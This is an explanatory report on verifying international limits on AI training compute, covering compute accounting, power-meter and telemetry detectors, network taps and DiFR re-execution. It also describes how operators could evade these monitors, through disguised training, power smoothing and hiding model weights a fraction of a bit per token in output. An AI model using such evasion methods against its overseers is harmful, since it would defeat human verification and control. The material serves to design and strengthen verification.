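Every tenfold increase in the number of chips cuts the share of computing that can go unexplained by a factor of ten. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a verifier enforcing a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have had to account for more than 99.95% of its computing. For a limit of 10^27, about 95% would have been enough. The unexplained share would have to be smaller still if hidden work ran in 8-bit arithmetic or at higher utilisation.

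Closing the accounts every month has limited value, because an operator can save an unfinished model and continue training it the next month. In 30 days, 5% of the 100,000-chip cluster's computing is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, but the verifier has to add the monthly remainders together. If the monthly errors of 5% were random and independent, they would partly cancel out, leaving an error of about 1.4% for the year, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the assumed MFU is too low, the errors favour the operator every month and don't cancel out.

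Power measurements give little reason to expect errors far below 5%. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that even with every extra restriction they considered, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 5.9% of an A100's peak capacity. They have not extended the result to whole data centres, but 5.9% of the peak capacity of 100,000 H100s would be 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP a year.

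Excluding some chips from the calculation would reduce the remainder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* distinguishes between showing what a chip did and showing what it could not have done. Linking groups of 128 chips only by slow cables, like those in MIRI's draft treaty, would show that no group could have contributed efficiently to a large training run, at least until distributed training improves. If 80,000 of the 100,000 chips are in such groups, an unexplained 5% of the other 20,000 comes to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the original figure.

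Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring from outside the chips will be imprecise. They think it suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing, which probably means their early years. Later there will be more chips, and better algorithms will allow a smaller undeclared share to do more harm.

### Honest operators with low utilisation

A verifier who assumes high efficiency will also suspect many innocent operators. Recent reports give a sense of how many hours honest developers would fail to explain if the verifier assumed an MFU of 40%:

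| Workload | Reported MFU | Chip-hours left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, main training run, running steadily | 21% | 48% |
| Beam, main training run, including slow restarts | 18% | 55% |
| Beam, mid-training on long texts | 13.7% | 66% |
| EngGPT2, average | 21% | 48% |
| EngGPT2, training on long texts | 14% | 65% |
| EngGPT2, mid-training | 8% | 80% |
| Training on NVIDIA's internal clusters, two-week average | About 20% | About 50% |

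The first three figures come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model developed on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips. The next three come from *EngGPT2* (2026), whose developers added up their training compute to see how EU rules would classify the model. None of these developers had an obvious reason to make their chips look slow, yet by this measure they would all appear to have hidden about half of their computing or more.

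The last row comes from Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA, who consider an MFU of 35–50% healthy. They found that only about 20% of the workloads on the company's clusters reported MFU. If the leading chipmaker lacked this figure for most of its own jobs, many operators would have to improve their records before a verifier could begin.

The figures that do exist may be wrong. One job on 288 chips reported an MFU of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the best on the clusters, but the software had used a faulty formula for the model's operations. The chips' counters showed 25.58%. A verifier who accepted the reported total would have credited the operator with about twice as much work as the chips had done. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to count the operations itself, from the model's design or by running parts of the program with measuring tools.

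To reduce false alarms, they suggest that the verifier assume an MFU that operators can achieve in practice, rather than a theoretical maximum. The verifier would still have a wide range of values to choose from. If it assumed 20%, the NVIDIA clusters would pass, but an operator that secretly reached 40% could hide half its chip-hours. Separate benchmarks for each stage of training would help, since the EngGPT2 figures differ so much between stages. Allowing for services that use their chips less efficiently to answer users faster would also help.

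The verifier could also help slow operators become more efficient, perhaps in return for payment. Baker and colleagues don't expect this to give operators much of an advantage, because developers commonly reach an MFU of around 50% in training already. The more recent figures make that look optimistic. Raising an operator's MFU from 20% to 40% would double the training it could do with the same chips, and a rival government may not want to give that much help to secure an agreement.

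### Workloads other than AI

Simulations and other scientific jobs have no model FLOP to enter in the formulas, and exempting them would leave a large gap in the accounting. If the operator of the 100,000-chip cluster could set aside 10% of its chips for science without further checks, it could use them to perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP of training in a year.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could avoid the problem by moving such work to ordinary processors or doing the same task with a neural network. A network that predicts the weather, for example, leaves the same kinds of records as other AI models. Neither solution would suit every scientist.

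Otherwise the verifier has to check the work itself. It might rerun parts of a simulation from saved states, much as it would for a training run, but somebody would have to design a protocol for each type of work. It could also classify a job as non-AI from the job's code, its data movement or the cluster's layout. This is easier, but it doesn't show that the job needed all the chip-hours the operator claimed. For work that isn't sensitive, such as a university's published climate model, inspectors could simply read the code and look at the results.

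Cryptocurrency mining produces evidence of the computation done. Miners try variants of a message until its hash meets some rare condition, such as starting with many zeros. Finding a suitable variant takes many attempts, but anyone can check it with one calculation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using these results to confirm that chips were mining. The results show that somebody did the computation, but not where, so an operator could buy them from the owner of specialised mining machines, present them as its own, and use its chips to train a model.

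### When the accounts do not balance

With errors of this size, a verifier would find an unexplained remainder in almost every account, so finding one does not prove a violation. Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly intrusive and costly responses.

The verifier would first ask the operator to explain the discrepancy. Arms control treaties have often set up permanent commissions where experts from both sides discuss such questions, and studies of those treaties found the commissions helpful. The operator's explanation should resolve many discrepancies, for instance when it produces records of a crash that forced it to repeat a week of training.

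If the explanation is unconvincing, the verifier could investigate the suspicious site or project more closely by re-executing more of the declared work, interviewing more staff and running extra tests. The expense and disruption of an investigation would give operators a reason to keep good records. Similarly, the IAEA remeasures the whole inventory of a nuclear site when it has doubts about it. Investigators at a data centre would have to depend on whatever records, measurements and saved models already existed, because recounting the chips would not help.

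The verifier could then ask for more access than the agreement normally allows. A confidential test usually reports only whether the operator passed, which is a single bit. Releasing a few kilobytes would give the verifier more information but might reveal a valuable algorithm. The two sides could also let people examine the declarations directly, starting with the operator's own employees, who might notice something false, and ending with the verifier's inspectors, who would read the code. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator temporarily shut down its chips.

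These steps are useful only if they are quick. A secret run on 5% of the cluster, or 5,000 chips, would reach 10^25 FLOP in 58 days at 40% utilisation. If the verifier closed the accounts every 30 days and then spent four weeks exchanging letters with the operator, the run would be finished before a closer investigation began. More frequent declarations would cost more but save time, up to the point where political deliberation became the slowest step.

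An operator might also keep every discrepancy small enough to be excusable. On the 100,000-chip cluster, an unexplained 1% would add up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP over a year, although no single month would look alarming. To deter this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could impose a partial penalty, or a penalty with some probability, when the evidence is ambiguous. Some honest operators would then be penalised merely for inefficient software, so the parties would have to agree in advance how large a discrepancy an operator may leave unexplained.

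## Power meters: experiments in detecting training

Baker and colleagues' methods of accounting for computation all rely on electrical measurements. During 2026, several researchers tested how well such measurements can show what kind of work chips did (training, inference or something unrelated to AI) and how much of it they did. Power readings have turned out to be good evidence of the kind of work but poor evidence of the amount. Researchers have so far measured only single chips and single servers, so the results for whole data centres rest on simulation.

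### A current probe on one chip

Current in a cable creates a magnetic field, which a coil clamped around the cable can pick up. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used such a coil on the power supply of one H200, an NVIDIA chip similar to the H100 but with more memory. The coil took about ten million readings a second. In a real inspection, the coil would belong to the verifier, so the operator's software could not alter the readings.

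The two researchers made 930 recordings of five seconds each. Of these, 510 covered training and 170 covered inference, using 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The other 250 covered non-AI tasks, such as sorting, and an idle chip. The researchers classified the recordings with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on an answer. The forest was right 97% of the time on models left out of its training data. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

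Training stands out mainly because of the optimiser update, when the chip applies the calculated adjustments to the weights. The chip spends most of this step moving data to and from memory, so its current briefly dips. Inference has no such step. A far slower probe can also record the difference, with accuracy still at 95% at about 38,000 readings a second. However, the inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, not the token-by-token writing of answers that makes up much of a real service's work.

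Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the forest on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the hardest. Adding a rule that looks for the dip left by the update raised this to at least 98%. They designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so an operator who knew about the rule might find another disguise that evades it.

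The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%. The 90-day run on 10,000 chips in the running example would then take 125 to 293 days. To finish in 90 days, the operator would need 14,000 to 33,000 chips. A verifier who knows how many chips an operator has can therefore estimate how much disguise the operator could use and still finish on time.

### The chip's own sensors

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' built-in sensors instead of a probe. They collected nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature and clock speed. Collecting them needs no new hardware and doesn't measurably slow the chip. The readings contain no weights, code or training data. The dataset covers 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop chip to the recent B200, with up to eight chips in one server.

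A random forest could tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. A verifier who tested every 30-second stretch separately would get almost 90 false alarms per chip per day. The verifier could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Because a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, the verifier could also wait until many stretches or many chips gave the same result.

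The researchers spent five rounds alternating between disguising training and improving the forest. They tried 20 families of disguise and tested each on a forest that had examples of only the others. Accuracy averaged 95% when the evader did not know how the forest worked, but fell to 43–87% when the evader could examine an earlier version of it. Rahman and Tajdari compare the second case to a developer who infiltrates the inspecting agency and steals its software. Once the researchers added examples of these disguises, the forest caught all of them, but a real evader would not provide such examples.

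Training was harder to hide when it ran on several chips. The forest caught at least 99.6% of these disguised runs, because the chips also have to exchange data, and those exchanges affect the readings. This is encouraging for verifiers, who care little about training on one chip.

The operator could falsify these readings, like those from the chips' other counters. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume hardware that protects the sensors, signs the readings and prevents anyone from changing the monitoring program. Kimpson and colleagues point out that such protections do not yet exist.

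An outside meter would also catch some power use that the chip's own sensors miss. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with the reading from a smart plug. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68–80 watts. Under some disguises, it used 180–230 watts, none of which appeared in the chip's readings.

### Checking the current against declared work

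Both random forests need examples of training, preferably including disguised training. The signature matching that Baker and colleagues suggest needs only recordings of the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of signature matching, done in November on one H200 with a coil read about 200,000 times a second. The recordings cover 23.4 hours of work with a small, 168-million-parameter language model.

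Kimpson built the detector from recordings of three declared activities: reading prompts, writing answers and idling. The recordings contained no examples of training, yet the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows in which training took place, including training disguised in five different ways. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes.

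The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only 28 minutes of that time. With so little data, the true false-alarm rate while the chip was serving users could be as high as six an hour.

The method depends heavily on the reference recordings, which can be wrong in two ways. The first is that they leave out a declared activity, so the monitor raises alarms whenever the operator does it. When idling was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because inspectors would notice it at once.

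A silent failure is more dangerous. In one test, Kimpson used idling to set the alarm threshold but left it out of the recordings that defined normal work. Idling then looked so abnormal that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 training episodes, but it also raised no alarm on declared work, so it appeared to work perfectly. Training in the reference recordings can have the same effect, so inspectors would have to make sure no training takes place while they record.

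They would also have to test the monitor regularly with work they know is training. In Kimpson's data, the working version flagged all such training, while the one that failed silently flagged 0.17%. A slightly weakened monitor may still pass this test by catching obvious training, yet miss disguised training.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself show a violation.

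### The rhythm of a large training run

Fitting a coil to every chip would be a lot of work at a site with 10,000 chips. A single meter on the building's power cable would be much simpler, and it might detect a feature of large training runs.

In a training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. When an H100 stops calculating to communicate, its power draw falls by about 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to absorb such changes. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) shows the same pattern in a power recording from racks of H100s and reports swings as high as hundreds of megawatts at some data centres.

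Electrical engineers study this rhythm because it can destabilise the grid. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models it as 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, because monitoring reports had linked AI data centres to oscillations of about one a second. In this model, the chips calculate for 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by an average of 30% for the rest of it. Faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 a second can also occur while the chips are calculating, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

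Not every run cycles at that rate, because the length of a step depends on the size of the model, the amount of text per step and the speed of the network. According to DeepSeek's report on V3, most of the training used batches of 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens each. At the speed DeepSeek's engineers reported, each full step would have taken about 20 seconds. Power may still have fluctuated faster within each step, but the main cycle would have been far slower than the one in Ko and Zhu's model.

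Inference has no comparable rhythm. A busy service continually adds and removes users' requests, so its workload changes from moment to moment.

### Tracking the rhythm from outside

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for this rhythm in October. The rhythm drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated chip or a congested network link slows the whole run, sometimes for hours. A test for one fixed frequency soon stops matching it. The team therefore used a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where researchers also look for a faint signal whose frequency drifts.

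The detector takes five minutes of power readings and works as follows:

1. It divides the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It divides each result by the median for that frame and takes the logarithm. This gives the contrast, which is high where one frequency stands out.
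4. It searches for the path through the 36 frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest score:

path score = (sum of contrasts along the path − total number of frequency steps the path moves) ÷ number of frames

A path can follow a rhythm whose frequency drifts, but it loses a point for every step up or down. Training scores well because it produces a strong line that moves slowly. The peaks from inference are scattered, and a path that jumps between them loses more than it gains. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of 0.91.

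The team tested the detector on simulated data centres, in which either one large training run or an inference service used 90% of the computing power and smaller jobs used the rest. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it detected every training run with a steady rhythm and 96% of those whose rhythm drifted most. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of the steady runs, but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

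A basic meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. Meters that record only the energy used in each 15-minute period would be useless for this purpose.

### Disguise at the level of a facility

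Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm, at 46 settings in all. The detector caught at least 95% of runs in 43 of those settings. The strongest disguise they found hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but a real run lasts for weeks, so evidence from many windows can be combined. When they combined the evidence over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, they caught 87% of the runs that used this disguise, including 44% within the first hour and 75% within six hours.

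Longer monitoring would not necessarily catch the rest. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not accumulate on average, so this test would probably never have flagged them. Whether a run went undetected depended partly on the natural speed of its rhythm.

The strongest disguise did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same text. When the team trained a model with 30 million parameters this way, it needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, or 81% more after the researchers adjusted the training settings. Another disguise hid fewer windows and needed 267% more. If the 93% applied to the running example, the hidden run would take 174 days instead of 90. Nobody knows whether it would, because frontier models are thousands of times larger.

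All of these detection rates come from simulated power data. The training part uses Ko and Zhu's model, which they based on published measurements but could not test against data from a whole data centre, because companies keep that data private. The team built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. This matters for the false-alarm rate, which depends on the power readings that ordinary inference produces.

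Some innocent work would cause false alarms. The team simulated five loads that trained no model but drew power in a rhythm similar to training, including inference requests that arrived in regular bursts and a chip's own power controller switching up and down. Every version of the detector they tried flagged these loads at least 97% of the time. They suggest keeping a list of each facility's known false signals, as gravitational-wave researchers do. Inspectors would need access to the facility's hardware to draw up the list.

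### Smoothing power for the grid

Operators may remove the rhythm for reasons unrelated to treaties. *EasyRider* reports that planners have refused some new data centres because of the instability training could cause. Its power supply spreads a sudden 80% fall in a rack's demand over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that draws extra power to fill the gaps in demand. The program "completely mitigated" the pulses on a large training cluster.

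Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate smoothing that flattens the load entirely, and they accept that it would stop a meter at the building's entrance from detecting training. If the smoothing comes from batteries or similar storage, the verifier could put a meter between the storage and the chips. It could also meter the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage were inside each rack, the verifier would need many more meters.

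Moving the meter helps less against a smoothing program that runs on the chips, because the program flattens the chips' own power demand. An agreement could forbid such programs at monitored sites, but the local grid operator might require some form of smoothing. Negotiators would have to resolve that conflict before relying on this detector.

### How much work a power reading can hide

Detecting training does not reveal how many FLOP the chips performed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, also from October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tried to calculate the largest amount of hidden work consistent with a given energy reading. They assumed that the meter is accurate and that the operator did all the work it declared, so only undeclared work remained to be estimated.

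The energy a chip uses has three parts:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

The overhead is the power that the chip draws even when it isn't calculating. The verifier knows the total and the number of declared operations, but has only ranges for the energy per operation and the overhead. The team measured those ranges on an A100. An operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Within the 16-bit format, the energy still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, largely because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. The overhead ranged from 60 to 101 watts, allowing for the meter's error.

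A cautious verifier has to assume the worst value for each unknown. The hidden work must then fit within two limits, both expressed as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format:

energy limit = declared share × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = (1 − declared share) × 2

Here 0.51 picojoules is the least energy a hidden operation can use, and 0.26 is the hidden work that uncertainty about the overhead would allow. The 2 appears because the A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. More declared work leaves more uncertainty about energy but less time for hidden work. The two limits meet at 1.16 when declared work takes 42% of the chip's capacity, so the energy reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the chip could have done in the declared format.

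This upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, since possibly no real workload combines all the worst values. To see how close an operator could come to it, the team ran cheating workloads on a real chip. One of them passed the energy test while hiding work equal to 41% of capacity. The true maximum for an A100 is therefore between 41% and 116%, and even 41% is too much for a verifier to ignore.

Further knowledge lowers the upper bound, with each row below adding to the ones above it:

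| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The total energy and the number format of the declared work | 116% of capacity |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-executing it at the same clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the AI workloads the team measured | 7.1% |
| The overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 5.9% |

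The later rows are much less certain than the first. Re-execution helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran, and nobody has a deployable way to check that from outside. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, the bound stays at about 100%. The 7.1% figure is based on two versions of one component of a language model, and other useful work might use less energy.

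The verifier could instead assume that anyone training secretly would use 16-bit numbers, which lowers the first bound from 116% to 66%. This assumption is reasonable for an A100, which has no 8-bit floating-point mode, but less so for newer chips, since DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic.

If the 34% bound applied to 10,000 H100s, the operator could hide about 10^26 operations in a year, ten times the European threshold. A power reading is therefore a weak basis for counting FLOP, even after the verifier has re-executed the declared work. However, the team used only the total energy, and moment-to-moment changes in power might narrow the range.

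### From one chip to a data centre

Some parts of detecting training should get easier as the number of chips grows. On a single A100, the rhythm of training changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because one chip has no others to wait for. In a large run, the fluctuations of chips working in step add together, while unrelated noise partly cancels out and grows only with the square root of the number of chips. With 10,000 chips in step, the rhythm would be 10,000 times as strong as one chip's, but the noise from their power controllers would be only about 100 times as strong.

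A detector built on one set of chips may not work on another. Rahman and Tajdari trained a forest on readings from the chips' own sensors. When they left one type of chip out of the training data, the forest still classified at least 99% of that type's ordinary work correctly. But a forest trained on a single consumer chip often did worse than chance on data-centre chips, so the verifier needs data from many types of chip.

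Classifiers trained on current-probe recordings have transferred less well. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's two classifiers from their published recordings and applied them to new recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained with disguised examples flagged all the declared prompt reading as training. The version trained without them missed one disguised run completely. Differences in the recording equipment may explain some of these errors, but inspectors would face such differences too.

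Declared work would also be far more varied in a real data centre. Kimpson's reference covered one small model over five days, and a reference recorded in a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A cloud provider might run hundreds of models for thousands of customers, each with its own pattern. Each pattern would need a recording, and nobody has measured how the number of false alarms would grow.

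These experiments used only NVIDIA chips. Google's and Huawei's chips may behave differently, and an international agreement would have to cover both. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record real training on several chips with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

The bound on hidden computation is hard to extend beyond one chip because the amount an operator could hide depends on how it divides declared work among its chips. Adding up the worst case for every chip would give a safe bound, but it would be too large to be useful.

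Power meters therefore suit some rules better than others. At a site where the operator may only run inference, a power rhythm typical of training is a reason to investigate, whatever the size of the run. Where an agreement allows training up to 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI's draft does with inspectors' approval, a permitted run and a forbidden one could have the same rhythm. The verifier would have to work out the size of the run from other evidence, such as its duration, the number of chips used and the data that passed between them.

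## Recording network traffic and re-running the work

The data entering and leaving a cluster are better evidence of how much computing it did than its power draw. A network tap can record these data by copying the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. If the record is trustworthy, a verifier can use it to re-run a sample of the declared work and check the computation itself. But the traffic contains customers' conversations and company secrets, so the verifier must be able to use the record without reading it.

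### One request, from recording to re-execution

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, sets out the process for two rival governments. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question:

1. The question enters the cluster through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way.
2. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets, without working out which packets belong to which question.
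3. An optical splitter sends the hashes to both the verifier and the operator, who note the time and store them.
4. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap sends the verifier nothing else.
5. The operator keeps the question, the answer and the settings needed to repeat the calculation, and lists which hashes belong to which piece of work.
6. Perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including one that covers this question.
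7. The operator loads the matching data into a sealed evaluation cluster at its own site. Computers there check that the data give the recorded hash, run the declared model on the question and compare the result with the recorded answer.
8. The verifier learns only whether the sample passed.

An operator that can't produce data to match a hash fails the test. If the data match but re-running the work gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the model or something may have malfunctioned. Cankaya warns that if malfunctions were common, a cheating operator could blame everything on them, and that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every malfunction as a violation.

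The sample can be small. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 randomly chosen hashes gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the cluster handles. In the running example, 0.1% of the computation is only 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Re-running the sample takes little compute. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the example's 10,000 chips could write 3,200 answers of 1,000 tokens each in under a fifth of a second.

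### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from June 2026, specifies a recording device in detail. The device sits between the data centre's internal network and the point where the operator removes the encryption used on the internet. The chips must have no other connection to the outside world.

Hashing alone would not stop an operator from sending hidden messages, because the sender can encode information in packet fields it sets freely, such as port numbers, and in the exact time it sends each packet. The gateway therefore overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Either side could hide messages in the random numbers if it chose them alone, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

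No chip in this design needs the trust of both sides. The verifier relies on its own hashing processor. The operator relies on its own device to resend the hashes at regular times, so that the processor can't signal through their timing. Glass splitters give each side a copy of what the other's device sends. Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these contain no electronics, and inspectors can examine them under a microscope. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two nuclear rivals would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

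Nobody has built the complete gateway, so its costs are estimates. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* expects a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months, with parts costing less than the engineers' time. The operator of a 100,000-chip data centre might have to store 1.26 million terabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, or less than 1% of the data centre's cost. This estimate is deliberately high because it assumes every token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the parts for taps at the edge of a 200,000-chip data centre would cost $885,000, about 0.01% of the site's cost.

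### Hidden work inside the cluster

The gateway is meant to keep the results of hidden work from getting out, though its designers acknowledge that it does not directly prevent the work itself. This is a serious obstacle to secret training, because the trained model is a large file, about a terabyte for one with 500 billion parameters, and an operator that can't get it out of the building can't run it elsewhere. Serving the model to outsiders through the gateway would also be risky, since re-running the work with the declared model would give different answers. But the operator could use the secret model inside the data centre, for example to do research, and send out only a short conclusion.

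The file might also leak out slowly. A verifier has to tolerate small differences between the recorded answers and its own, and an operator can use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Across 200,000 chips at full capacity, this adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to send a terabyte in under three days. The 10,000 chips in the example would need about 46 days. An operator could also encode information in faked hardware failures, but only at about 1,000 bits a day from the larger cluster, so sending the file this way would take millions of years. More exact re-execution would therefore reduce the remaining leakage the most.

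To find the hidden work itself, the verifier needs other evidence, such as a comparison of the recorded output with what the chips could have produced. At 2,000 tokens a second each, 10,000 chips produce about 155 trillion tokens in 90 days. If the record contains half that many, roughly half of the chip time needs another explanation, and the verifier has to return to compute accounting to look for it.

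Tapping the cables between chips would give more direct evidence, because a large training run constantly sends intermediate results over those cables. Cankaya estimates that sampling this traffic would cost 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's price. However, chips in the same rack often communicate over copper, which is much harder to tap than optical fibre. Google connects more than 9,000 of its chips in one group, so taps placed between groups could miss an entire frontier training run.

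The verifier could also test what the chips have in memory. It would fill the memory with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces back, with a deadline too short for the operator to fetch them from elsewhere. An operator that had kept a secret model in place of some of the data would fail, so passing would require erasing any half-trained model in that memory. Cankaya expects the test to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. Customers would have to wait while it ran.

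Recording traffic at the network's edge suits inference better than training, because a question and its answer both pass through the gateway, while most training traffic stays on the internal network. To check declared training, the verifier still has to re-run segments from saved checkpoints, as in proof-of-learning. Taps on the storage network could at least record when the operator saved each checkpoint, which would make it harder to invent a training history afterwards.

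### Why the same question can get different answers

A model can give different answers to the same question, which complicates re-execution. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different answers, although the software always chose the most likely token. Rounding causes the differences, as it does in repeated training runs. In a chatbot service, the order in which a chip adds numbers depends partly on how many other customers' requests it is processing. The type of chip and the software also affect the results.

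The rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The rest of the answer then continues from a different token, and the two texts may soon have little in common.

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", avoids this by comparing one token at a time. The verifier runs its own copy of the model on the operator's text up to each point and calculates which token should come next. Because the whole answer already exists, the chips can process its tokens in parallel, typically three to five times as fast as generating them.

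Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, which the verifier has to reproduce. In a common method, the software adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the operator and verifier can share. The verifier then calculates:

total score = model's score + temperature × random number

divergence = highest total score − total score of the operator's token

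Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose the verifier's totals are 12.31 for "car", 12.30 for "vehicle" and 9.00 for "boat". If the operator's answer contains "car", the divergence is zero. "Vehicle" gives 0.01, which rounding could explain. "Boat" gives 3.31, which is probably too large to be a rounding difference. More than 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs, so the verifier averages the divergence over many tokens.

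### How well DiFR detects a changed model

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. In some set-ups, they ran the model honestly but with different chips or software. In others, they secretly changed something, for example by storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory and computation.

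DiFR distinguished the 4-bit models from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. In one attack, the attacker adjusted the temperature until a compressed model had the same average likelihood as the real one. DiFR still detected the change, while a simpler test that measures only the likelihood the model assigns to the operator's tokens did little better than guessing.

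This matters for counting FLOP because an operator that declares a large model but secretly runs one that needs less compute frees chip-hours. If the 10,000 chips in the example were supposed to spend 90 days on inference but a model half the size did the work, 5,000 of them could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training.

The results were weaker for the 30-billion-parameter model, a mixture of experts, when the verifier accepted answers from two types of chip. The basic score then missed a small rise in temperature and a rare fault in choosing tokens. It caught both when the operator and verifier used the same chips and software. One legitimate program also differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit change did, so the operator and verifier would have to agree beforehand on which software to accept. Frontier models are far larger than any of the three models tested.

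A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed samples of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. But the operator has to save those samples, and they show only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it, so an operator could insert a hidden message and still pass the check.

Another approach removes the rounding differences. *EigenAI* (2026) restricts each service to one type of chip and fixed software, so a verifier can require an identical result. This test is stronger, but the verifier needs the same hardware. Cryptographic proofs would avoid re-execution, but according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), they can add 15 minutes for each token from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about three weeks.

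### Two pilots

Two companies are trying to turn these components into working systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, as it explains in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It is also experimenting with memory wipes and power analysis. Amodo has not reported any results from the pilot.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, is setting up a testbed in a government-funded research institute, using two servers with eight H100s each. According to the company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the system will check where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded. It will record measurements of network traffic but not copy the contents, so it will reveal less than a full tap and support a weaker check.

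The host institute will choose the attacks, and Lucid will not see the test plan in advance. The two must agree on publication rules before testing starts, and they will publish failures as well as successes. This separation helps because engineers who test their own system may miss the flaws they overlooked when designing it.

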